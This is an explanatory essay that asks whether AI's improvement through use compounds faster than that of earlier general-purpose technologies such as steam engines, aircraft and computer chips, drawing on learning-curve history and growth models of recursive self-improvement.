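# Do AI systems that improve through use compound differently from earlier general-purpose technologies?

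## The claim and its premises

A general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving over a long period, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a candidate. A popular argument holds that AI is a special case because it gets better the more people use it, whereas a hammer or a computer stays as its makers made it. According to this argument, AI's progress therefore compounds, meaning that each gain increases the next by enough to keep the growth rate from falling as the system improves. If that is right, AI should advance faster than earlier technologies, and their record is a poor guide to its future.

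The definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose 1995 article attributed whole eras of growth to a handful of such technologies. They gave these technologies three properties. The first is wide use. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) gives the example of a better bread oven, which helps bakers, whereas steam power was used in mines, factories, ships and railways. The second is continued improvement, as when successive steam engines burned less coal for the same work. The third is complementary invention, which economists also call co-invention. Manufacturers gained more from electric motors than lower energy bills because they also reorganised whole factories around them.

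This third property already contains a feedback loop, in which today's output becomes an input to tomorrow's improvement. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain that an invention in the producing industry makes research more productive in the industries that use it, and their inventions then lead to further invention by the producers. On their account, this loop separates general-purpose technologies from other useful ones and works against the tendency of research to yield less and less. Feedback alone therefore cannot distinguish AI from steam or electricity. Any difference must lie in how strong or fast AI's loops are, or in what passes through them. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open whether AI is a new general-purpose technology or a late extension of the information technology that has been spreading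 since the 1950s.

### Models, weights and releases

The AI systems in the current debate are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code. Each is an artificial neural network, made up of a very large number of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another, and everything the model can do depends on these weights.

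Training sets the network's weights. They start out random, and a training program adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs come close to what the developer wants. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network is trained to predict text from an enormous collection. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scores are based on people's judgements of the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

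When the developer is satisfied, it fixes the weights and releases the result as a numbered version. Deployment means running that version for users. An ordinary model's weights do not change during deployment. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, explains that they stay the same even when a user praises an answer or corrects a mistake. The model's apparent memory is a separate store of notes from earlier conversations, which the software can add to the model's input when needed. The article compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes tattooed on his skin.

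The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a coding assistant that finished training in January. It does not know the software libraries released in March, and it repeats a mistake that its users have corrected a hundred times. Looking up documents helps with the first problem but does not change the model's weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says whole products have the same problem and are often no better on day 500 than on day one, despite the logs collected in between.

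A system can get round this by keeping better notes or revising its own written instructions, and Gradient Flow counts either as continual learning as long as the improvement lasts. But in July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues) still presented how to make language models learn continually as the field's next question.

Taken literally, the claim that an AI system improves as people use it is false for most individual models in service. Systems do improve from one version to the next, but whether use contributes to that depends on what the developer carries over.

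### How the claim developed

The slogan is older than the systems people now apply it to. The publisher Tim O'Reilly wrote that "the service automatically gets better the more people use it" in *What Is Web 2.0* (2005), where he explained the label "Web 2.0" for websites and services built on their users' participation. He was describing BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes fragments of it to others, so popular files arrive faster. BitTorrent improves because its users contribute bandwidth, not because it learns, so the improvement disappears when they leave. This is a network effect, like the one that makes a telephone more useful when more people own one.

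O'Reilly also described another mechanism. He observed that few users will take the trouble to contribute on purpose, so successful companies design their services to collect data as a by-product of ordinary use. His example was Google, which had no scheduled software releases and whose search engine was worth as much as the data it managed. The abstract of O'Reilly (2007) combines the two mechanisms, describing a continually updated service that improves as more people use it and draws on the data they provide. *Redefining Web 2.0*, a blog post of December 2006, objected that O'Reilly's rule about getting better with more use described social software better than the web in general, and relayed a reader's question about what the rule meant.

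Soon after, Johnson (2008), a blogger on technical writing, contrasted O'Reilly's definition with ordinary things. "Your car doesn't get better the more you use it," Johnson wrote, adding music tracks and bank accounts as further examples. Johnson found the definition almost paradoxical because it reversed a natural law of use.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly turned the slogan into a claim about AI. In 2009, the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything, and Kelly answered that it would be a cheap and ubiquitous artificial intelligence that grew out of the web. He argued that the web learns more as people use it, that people use it more as it learns, and that a smarter system also earns more money, which makes it smarter still. He described the web's intelligence as growing with increasing returns, accelerating with every click, and expected it to be hundreds of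 times more disruptive than electrification. Kelly returned to the subject in *Wired* in 2014. His own summary of that article, *How to Use Artificial Intelligence*, includes the prediction that only two or three major providers would survive, because AI would follow network effects.

Economists made a different form of the argument. A conventional program carries out steps that a programmer has written, while a machine-learning program can work out from examples how inputs relate to outputs. By 2017 productivity economists were citing this ability as a reason to think that AI differs from earlier technologies. One of their illustrations was self-driving cars, where a whole fleet can learn from an odd situation that one car records. But learning from examples does not necessarily mean learning from use, since a developer may buy its examples or collect them before it has any customers.

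Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* that services with AI inside them gather feedback from users, the feedback improves the models, and the better models attract more users. They worked at Google and its parent company Alphabet, which had an obvious interest in the argument, but they did not present the cycle as new and likened it to the network effects of earlier technologies. Their main example of continual, compounding improvement was the computer, whose power had doubled roughly every 18 months for decades, while cars and trains did not improve at a similar rate. This example makes it harder to group computers with tools like the hammer.

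In the same month, the software engineer Kent Beck asked in *ChatGPT's Second Derivative* (2024), "Will the use of ChatGPT accelerate the rate at which ChatGPT improves?" The second derivative of a quantity is the rate at which its rate of change is itself changing. Beck's accompanying sketch has one loop that improves a technology, a second that slows the improvement, and a third, with a question mark beside it, that improves the first.

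More recent statements of the claim focus on mechanisms other than customers' clicks. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (November 2025) discusses another mechanism. Human researchers are an important input to making AI models, and if AI can do their work, the supply of that input could grow enormously. The essay adds that nobody yet knows how well this works.

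### The argument in four steps

Put together from these versions, the argument has four premises, the last of which is really its conclusion:

1. Earlier tools did not improve by being used.
2. Using AI produces something that improves AI.
3. Each improvement raises the next one at least in proportion.
4. Forecasts drawn from earlier technologies are therefore too slow.

The first premise gets much of its appeal from comparing a single hammer with a whole series of AI models. *The Third Paradigm of Compound Growth*, a personal essay that defends a version of the claim, gives the usual example of a hammer that does not adapt to your grip after a hundred blows and a spreadsheet that is as blank for the eleventh budget as it was for the first. In these examples, only the user improves. The essay then concedes that hammers, machines and software did get better, through new materials, redesign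 and new versions. But language models also mostly improve this way. A deployed model, like a single hammer, stays largely unchanged, and both technologies improve across successive versions. A fair comparison would require knowing how far the use of earlier technologies guided their redesign, a process that economists call learning by using.

Premise 2 is much easier to satisfy. Almost any business that earns money from AI and spends some of it on better AI satisfies it. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how large the improvements must be. If one round of use improves the system by 10 units, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on by halves, every round brings an improvement, but the total never passes 20.

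The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, and even Beck's question does not go quite far enough here. If a system's capability in successive years is 100, 121, 144 and 169, the yearly gains are 21, 23 and 25, so improvement is speeding up and the second derivative is positive. Yet the growth rate falls from 21 per cent to 19 and then to about 17, so progress accelerates without compounding. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how much depends on the returns to accumulated capability. If each further increment is harder to achieve than the last, growth decays towards zero. If returns are increasing, capability in a simple model becomes infinite in finite time. Ideas may get harder to find, but capable machines may help to find them. Showing that a loop exists does not show which effect is stronger.

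Even if the first three premises held, the fourth would need some care, because AI's capability could compound for years while output statistics barely moved. The economic benefits of general-purpose technologies have tended to arrive late. Agrawal and colleagues review evidence that measured productivity falls in the first years after firms invest in information technology and rises only afterwards, a pattern known as the J-curve. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a debate over whether AI was on such a curve, and quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI was everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data.

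There is another gap between premises 3 and 4. The historical growth rates of steam, electricity and computing already include the effects of any feedback loops those technologies had, so a forecaster who extrapolates from them implicitly allows for loops of ordinary strength. To conclude that the forecast is too slow, one must show that AI's loops are stronger than those of the earlier technologies, not just that AI has them.

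### Four meanings of "use"

The word "use" in premise 2 covers at least four different things.

In the oldest sense of "improving through use", the developer trains the next version of a system on the questions customers type, the answers they click on and the errors they correct. This user-data loop improves the system only when a new version is released, and only if the developer keeps the data and the data contain something the model lacks.

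A system can also improve from its own experience. For example, an assistant might fail at a task on Monday and do better on Tuesday, without a new version, because it has changed its notes, instructions or weights. The improvement may benefit only one customer. An assistant that has learned the habits of one firm's programmers is no more useful to another firm unless someone transfers what it learned.

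In the research loop, the relevant users are the developer's own staff, who use AI systems to write code, run experiments and propose ideas for the models that will replace those systems. The loop doesn't require outside customers, so a laboratory could in principle run it with a model it never released.

The last loop is revenue, which the company spends on computing power and researchers. This loop requires only that the technology sells. Railway companies also put fares into new track, so it is the least distinctive of the four loops, though it could still be powerful.

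A developer can have some of the four loops without the others. One that promises never to train on its customers' conversations gives up the first loop but keeps the fourth. Another might learn a great deal from hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing. One loop can also limit another. If AI systems propose more experiments than a laboratory's computers can run, more research labour adds little until revenue has paid for more computers.

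Writers on the subject often shift from one sense to another, as Kelly did in 2009 when he combined learning from clicks and earning from customers in one chain. Each link needs its own evidence. The share of a company's code that its models write is evidence about the research loop, but it doesn't establish whether anything customers type improves the next model. Similarly, rising sales show that money is available for the next model, but not how much improvement that money will buy.

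## How earlier technologies improved through use

Engineers and economists have long collected evidence that earlier tools improved through use, contrary to premise 1. They describe two kinds of learning. In learning by doing, a product's makers get better at making it as they produce more. In learning by using, people find out how a product performs only by running it, and what they learn changes how they run it or how its makers build the next one.

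### Learning by doing

Manufacturers noticed the effect long before anyone measured it carefully. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, reported an estimate that the first copy of a newly invented machine costs about five times as much as the second. Karl Marx repeated the estimate in *Capital*. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg discussed both men in *Inside the Black Box*, in a passage that the blog post *trail-blazers generally go bankrupt* (2022) reproduces.

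The standard measurement comes from the aircraft industry. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published graphs that set the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, explains that Wright's curves looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales. That shape means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The rule is now known as the experience curve, or Wright's law:

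cost = a × X^(−w)

Here X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and w is roughly the percentage by which unit cost falls when X rises by one per cent. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, which economists call a 20 per cent learning rate, then 2^(−w) = 0.8 and w is about 0.32. After ten doublings, X is 1,024 times its starting value and the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, of its starting level.

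Cumulative output doubles less often over time if annual output stays level. A factory that makes 1,000 units a year needs one more year to double its first year's total, then two years to double it again, then four, then eight. Its costs keep falling, but more slowly each year. They fall at a steady yearly rate only if output grows exponentially.

Henderson writes in *The Experience Curve* that the Boston Consulting Group introduced the name "experience curve" later, in 1966, to distinguish the behaviour of a product's overall cost from the familiar decline in labour hours, typically 10 to 15 per cent per doubling. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright himself avoided calling his result a learning curve, and only one of Wright's three explanations was clearly about an organisation learning. Practice made workers more proficient,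 but a longer production run also spread machine setup time over more airplanes, a saving that requires no learning.

Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into the theory of economic growth with his 1962 article *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. He treated experience as a by-product of investment. Arrow argued that workers learn less and less from repeating the same task, but that each new machine gives them new problems to learn from.

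Mishina studied the cause of one of these curves at the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber during the Second World War. In September 1941 each airframe, meaning the airplane without its engines and weapons, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour. By August 1944 it took 15,316, a fall of 89 per cent. A conventional experience curve fitted to the data gives a 27.9 per cent fall in hours for each doubling of cumulative output. Workers' growing skill could not explain so large a fall, since newcomers had largely replaced the skilled craftsmen. Hours also kept falling long after investment in the plant had stopped. Mishina credits the managers, who learned to keep parts flowing through a crowded building.

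Then Boeing cut back B-17 production to make room for a newer bomber. Labour per airframe rose, reaching 21,357 hours in December 1944, although the formula predicted a further fall because cumulative output was still growing. Mishina concluded that the plant had learned only while it was raising its production rate above its previous peak, and not from repetition alone.

One factory is weak evidence for a general law, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, reached a different result with many more products. They collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in American wartime production, along with cost data for more than 500 military products. In an ordinary market, a falling price attracts buyers, so low costs may cause high output rather than result from it. Wartime data help with this problem, which affects most experience curves,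 because military needs largely determined how much the factories made.

Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience with the particular product and about half to a general trend over time. At Ford, production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, yet the labour needed per vehicle continued to fall. Lafond and colleagues write that Mishina's finding does not generalise in their data. They also found that the effect of experience varied widely between products, and they could not separate learning on the job from research spending that grows with output. Even so, their estimate usefully corrects the simple curve, because crediting experience with the whole decline would overstate its effect about twofold.

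A defender of premise 1 could accept all of this, because building a bomber is different from flying one. Similarly, a hammer manufacturer can cut its costs without learning anything from carpenters.

### Learning by using

Rosenberg answered that objection in his work on aircraft engines. In *Learning by using* (1983), a chapter of *Inside the Black Box*, he argued that economists had overlooked a form of learning that was probably becoming more important as technology grew more complex. He focused mainly on minor improvements, because they determine how much a major invention eventually raises productivity.

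He argues that designers cannot predict exactly from scientific knowledge how the many interacting parts of a complex machine will behave in use. The machine may run for years under heat, pressure or vibration, and some faults and strengths appear only after long service. Users therefore learn things the maker could not have known when the machine left the factory.

Rosenberg's example was the Pratt & Whitney JT3D, a jet engine for airliners. Its maintenance costs rose during the first year because service exposed unforeseen design problems. The engine ran hotter than its lubricants could tolerate, and parts wore out too quickly. Once mechanics and engineers had dealt with these problems, maintenance costs dropped sharply, typically falling to 30 per cent of their initial level over a decade of operation. The engineers also prepared repair manuals, tools, spare parts and training for later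 engines while they were still designing them.

Rosenberg divided the results of this learning into embodied and disembodied knowledge. Embodied knowledge goes into the design of the hardware, as when a manufacturer changes a part that wears out. Disembodied knowledge changes only how people operate the machine, as when an airline learns how long it can safely wait between inspections. A chatbot user who discovers a better way to phrase requests has also gained disembodied knowledge.

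### The Cornish pumping engine

The best-documented early case of learning by using comes from the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, where steam engines pumped out floodwater. Coal had to come by sea from Wales and was expensive, so the mine owners cared about fuel efficiency. They rated engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal.

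*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) gives the early figures. The engineer John Smeaton reached a duty of 9.45 million in 1772 by systematically varying the parts of a model engine. James Watt's design, which condensed the steam in a separate vessel, reached 18 million and later 26 million. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mines a third of the fuel savings and refused to license the design to local engineers who wanted to improve it. When the patent expired in 1800, the mines stopped paying these fees, but they also neglected their engines, and there was little progress for about a decade.

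In 1811 a group of mine managers in Cornwall began publishing a monthly report on the county's pumping engines. Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, compiled the report, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. It listed each engine's technical details, operating procedures and duty (the work done per bushel of coal), so any engineer could see which designs performed best. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a pumping engine that used high-pressure steam, and he left others free to copy it.

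The gains that followed were large. In an 1844 treatise quoted by Nuvolari, William Pole wrote that improvements since 1821 had raised the average engine's duty from 28 million to above 50 million, and the best engines' duty from 47 million to more than 100 million. The average therefore rose by about 2.5 per cent a year over 23 years. Pole found it difficult to say who had made which improvement because so many were small.

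These engines fit Rosenberg's account closely. Nuvolari notes in *Data for engineering design* that they ran 24 hours a day and that high-pressure steam put great strain on the valves, beams and pumps. Engineers had no adequate theory of why such steam saved fuel, so they altered a design, ran the engine and compared the results. Changing one part often meant adjusting others, and the need for these adjustments might also become clear only after a period of use.

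The reports also depended on unusual incentives. Investors typically held shares in several mines, so they gained when any engine in the district improved. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, and a good published result helped an engineer win the next job. Patenting went out of favour. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.38 per cent in the period up to 1812 to 0.89 per cent between 1813 and 1852, even as its engines took the lead.

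Nuvolari credits this sharing of information with a marked acceleration in progress. The timing supports him, but Trevithick's high-pressure engine arrived at almost the same time, and the copper mines were expanding and buying new engines, so the timing can't isolate the effect of the reports. Rapid improvement ended around 1846, when the engineers ran into diminishing returns. After the 1850s, as the mines declined, the average duty slowly fell. The reports kept appearing until 1904, so the feedback continued for more than half a century after rapid improvement ended.

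Even the best results spread slowly. In 1838 one critic calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and refused to believe the Cornish figures. British engineers outside Cornwall generally preferred Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s.

### Machine tools and computer chips

A better pumping engine saved coal but did little to help anyone design the next one. Some other technologies before AI did contribute directly to their own improvement.

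Machine tools are powered machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal parts for other machines, including new machine tools. A more accurate lathe can cut a more accurate screw, which can then guide the cutting edge of the next lathe. Agrawal and colleagues cite Rosenberg's 1963 study of the American industry to show that a broad range of innovations raised its productivity in the nineteenth century. Rosenberg showed that makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles all needed to cut and grind metal in similar ways, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one customer could sell the solution to the others. In the 1860s, a gunmaker's need for a better way to cut the grooves in drill bits led to the universal milling machine. The machine also proved useful for making gears and many other parts, including parts of machine tools.

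Computing has the clearest loop of this kind. Engineers use computers to lay out new chips and simulate them before they are made. No team could do this by hand for a chip with billions of transistors. Faster chips make faster computers, which engineers can use to design more complicated chips.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that computing performance had improved more than a trillion-fold since people calculated by hand. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites his work for a steady decline in computing costs that had begun by the end of the 1940s. It also compares two graphics processors, the kind of chip that now trains most AI models. One that cost $349 in 2007 could perform 0.3 trillion operations a second, while one that cost $299 in 2024 could perform 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of calculation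 therefore fell by a factor of almost 60 in 17 years.

Computers help design the next generation of chips, but that help has not kept chips from becoming harder to improve. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher was contributing a much smaller percentage improvement, despite having vastly better computers.

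This figure is net of the labour that better design tools saved, which was presumably a great deal. But the difficulty of each further step grew faster than the help the tools gave. Chip density kept growing at a roughly constant rate for decades because companies kept adding researchers. The loop in chip design was powerful, but it did not sustain that rate by itself.

### Inventions that change research itself

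Economists call a technology an "invention of a method of invention" if it gives researchers a new way to make many different discoveries. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern asked whether AI was one. Earlier examples include the microscope, which let biologists see organisms they had not known existed.

An ordinary invention raises productivity growth while people are adopting it, and the effect fades once everyone has it. A better research method can raise growth for much longer because it makes later discoveries easier. Suppose a new instrument lets a laboratory make twelve useful discoveries a year instead of ten. The number then stays at twelve, and it keeps rising only if some of the discoveries lead to better instruments, as happened with machine tools and computers.

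Cockburn, Henderson and Stern were writing about the machine learning that preceded generative AI. Baily and colleagues note their point that it helps with research in which people must search through many possibilities at a high cost for each one. A chemist looking for a new alloy, for example, can use a model to predict which mixtures deserve a physical experiment. Baily and colleagues then ask what generative AI adds, and they sort the possibilities into four groups:

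- In observation, it can reconstruct missing or blurred parts of an image or a dataset.
- In analysis, it can find patterns in large collections of text that researchers could not otherwise study.
- In communication, it can draft grant applications and reviews of earlier research.
- In organisation, simulated copies of equipment or patients may let researchers do with smaller institutions.

Baily and colleagues conclude that there is "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention of this kind. Some of that evidence is weak. Their index of AI-related patents had already risen by 50 per cent to its new level by 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, and it measures research about AI more than research done with AI. They also count about 60 listed companies a quarter that mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" after a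 jump in 2023. This suggests that companies are using AI in research, or at least talking about it, but it does not establish that they discover more per researcher. Baily and colleagues leave open whether drafting with AI saves time once someone has checked and edited the result. Whether these models can uncover the laws behind what they observe is also in dispute.

### What remains of the premise

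Earlier technologies did improve through use, so premise 1 is false as a statement about steam engines, aircraft or computers in general. It is true only in the narrower sense that an individual machine did not improve itself by running. Its users had to notice something, pass it on and pay for a change, and the change reached other machines one at a time. How much software and AI have changed this process depends on four practical differences, and a hammer, a Cornish engine, a search engine and a chatbot differ widely on them.

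| | Where the learning is stored | Who must act on it | How long a cycle takes | What it takes to reach units in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | The carpenter's hands and the maker's designs | The toolmaker | Years or decades | Each owner must buy a new hammer |
| Cornish engine | Published reports and engineers' experience | Engineers, with the mine investors' money | A month for new figures, often much longer for a new design | Someone must alter or replace each engine |
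| Search engine | Records of searches and clicks, and the software that ranks results | Engineers, with much of the routine work automated | From minutes to months, depending on the change | The company updates its own servers |
| Chatbot | Conversation records, stored notes and the next version's weights | The developer's staff, who select data, train and test | Usually months for a new version | The company puts the new version on its servers |

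AI compares most favorably with the hammer, which may be why people choose that comparison. A hammer has few parts, its users understand it well, and there is little left to learn from using it. The Cornish engine is a harder comparison because every engineer in the district received its performance data each month, while a chatbot's conversation records normally stay with one company. Mine engineers could therefore learn from their rivals' failures in a way that competing AI developers mostly cannot.

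The popular idea of a system that improves through use fits search engines better than chatbots, because a search engine's software can count which results people choose and adjust the ranking with little human involvement. A chatbot's developer has to decide which conversations are worth learning from, run the training and check that the new version has not become worse at something else. In this respect, a chatbot in 2026 still resembles a jet engine, whose makers study reports on engines in service and apply what they learn to a later model.

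The clearest difference from earlier technologies is how improvements reach users. When a Cornish engineer found a better valve, each mine had to pay for one and stop its pump to fit it. A company that improves software on its own servers can give every user the improvement the same day. All online software has this advantage, though, and search engines had it long before chatbots did.

Cheap distribution also reduces the variety that developers can learn from. Cornish engineers learned by comparing different engine designs, which stayed in use alongside one another for decades. When millions of people use the same AI model, its developer can learn a lot about that model but very little about the alternatives. To compare them, the developer has to create variety on purpose, for instance by giving different groups of users different versions.

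A shorter cycle could make AI improve faster even if each round of learning is no more productive than it was in Cornwall. If each round improves a technology by 5 per cent, one round every five years gives a growth rate of about 1 per cent a year, while one every three months gives about 22 per cent. But this assumes that makers learn as much from three months of use as they did from five years. If the improvement in each round shrinks in proportion to the round's length, to about 0.25 per cent, the yearly rate is still about 1 per cent.

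## When a feedback loop compounds

Premise 3 is that AI's rounds of learning can keep up their pace, with each improvement raising the next at least in proportion. A short equation makes this premise precise.

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the amount of calculation a dollar buys, and suppose that its speed of improvement depends only on the level already reached:

dA/dt = A^e

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The exponent e is an elasticity, the percentage change in dA/dt that results from a 1 per cent change in A. If e is 0.5, a technology that is 1 per cent better improves about 0.5 per cent faster. The table shows how A grows from a starting level of 1.

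| Time | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.25 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |

With e = 0 there is no feedback, yet the technology still improves indefinitely. With e = 0.5, feedback raises the technology's gain from 1 unit per unit of time at the start to 3 at time 4. But its level is then 9, so its growth rate has fallen from 100 per cent to 33 per cent. The series 100, 121, 144 and 169, which earlier illustrated acceleration without compounding, also follows a curve with e = 0.5.

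At e = 1, the growth rate is the same at every level of A, so A grows exponentially. Above 1, the growth rate rises with A. At e = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. The growth rate reaches 500 per cent at time 4, and A becomes infinite at time 5. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then because something it leaves out, such as electricity, runs short.

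A loop therefore compounds if e is at least 1 and produces self-sustaining acceleration if e is above 1. The answer to Beck's question about ChatGPT is "yes" for any e above 0, which is a much weaker condition.

A short record may not show which side of the boundary a technology is on. Each doubling takes 2^(1−e) times as long as the last, which is about 7 per cent longer for e = 0.9 and about 7 per cent shorter for e = 1.1. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, the doubling time has doubled for e = 0.9 and halved for e = 1.1. But after only two or three doublings, a forecaster with noisy data would probably see exponential growth in both cases.

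### Research with a growing staff

Technologies also improve because people work on them, and the number of people changes. The standard way to include them comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published his model of research in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast improvements become harder to find as A rises. The exponent 1 − β corresponds to e, so if β is positive, the growth rate falls when the number of researchers stays constant.

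A growing staff can hide this. If L grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the staff grows by 4 per cent a year, the technology improves by about 8 per cent a year for as long as the hiring continues, even though the strength of its feedback is only 0.5. Once the hiring stops, the growth rate starts to fall. Chip density similarly grew at a steady rate while companies kept adding researchers.

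An exponential record, then, does not prove that a technology compounds by itself, because growth in its inputs may have driven the progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count acceleration as self-sustaining only if progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power used for training. They note that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

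### Multiplying and adding elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's model to AI, with A standing for algorithmic efficiency. If a better training method lets a developer reach the same capability with half the compute, A doubles. By one measure they give, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

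Algorithmic efficiency can speed up its own growth by two routes. Earlier discoveries directly help or hinder later ones, as in Jones's model. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a route with several steps by multiplying the elasticities along it. They then add the strengths of the routes and use the total in place of e.

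Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.8 per cent. The route through AI then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct route also has a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.8, and the growth rate falls as the technology improves. If AI became more useful to researchers, so that a 1 per cent gain in capability sped up research by 1.4 per cent, the route through AI would have a strength of 0.7 and the total would be 1.1. Progress would then accelerate with no increase in staff or compute. One rough estimate puts the actual total still below 1 but rising.

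Because the elasticities multiply, one weak step, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, weakens the whole loop. On this analysis, even if AI does all the research, an intelligence explosion might not happen, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the researchers get better. This differs from the view of the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to such an explosion.

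The elasticities can also change as the technology advances. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, and no improvement to that process can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the condition for acceleration holds for a while and then fails. A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If a program already uses half a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its speed on that chip.

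*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of AI research labour would combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is its output per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, but more researchers do not necessarily make up for lower ability. The paper rejects as implausible a benchmark model in which enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that criticism is right, treating human researchers and copies of AI systems as interchangeable labour overstates how much efficiency gains alone can strengthen the feedback loop.

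Acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. The loop depends on AI getting better at improving algorithms, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may not improve equally at everything else. AI may improve rapidly at tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as making a program run faster, but slowly at less well-defined work. Premise 3 could then hold for algorithms without giving premise 4 much support.

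### When several things accumulate

Companies accumulate chips and data as well as algorithms, and each of these can help produce the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to a network of research sectors in which discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive.

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in its own sector by 0.5 per cent and in the other by 0.6 per cent. Neither sector would compound if the other stood still, because 0.5 is below 1. But when both improve by 1 per cent, research in each goes 1.1 per cent faster, so progress in both accelerates. This happens only if each sector helps the other. If better software helped chip designers but better chips did nothing for software research, the combined strength of the feedback would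 stay at 0.5.

For more complicated networks, the calculation starts from a table of how strongly each stock speeds up the growth of every other stock. The table's dominant eigenvalue summarises the combined strength of all the loops and must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. In the two-sector example it is 1.1.

Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. This weakens a common objection to the popular argument, because even if software research cannot compound on a fixed number of chips, the wider system still might. But the wider system includes factories and power stations, which take longer to build than software takes to write, so a loop of the same strength may run much more slowly.

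Cunningham and colleagues include data among the stocks that accumulate. More capable AI raises output, or in a narrower reading one company's revenue, and the additional activity produces more data for improving AI. This route does not involve algorithmic research. If data accumulate in proportion to output, the strength of the route is the response of output to capability multiplied by the response of capability to data.

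### The user-data loop

The slogan about systems that get better as more people use them describes the same loop, with use in place of output. Let D be a company's stock of user data and let quality grow with it:

quality = D^a

Better quality attracts more use:

use = quality^n

If each unit of use adds one unit of data, then

dD/dt = D^(a×n)

This is the equation from the start of the section, with a × n in place of e. User data compound only if a × n is at least 1.

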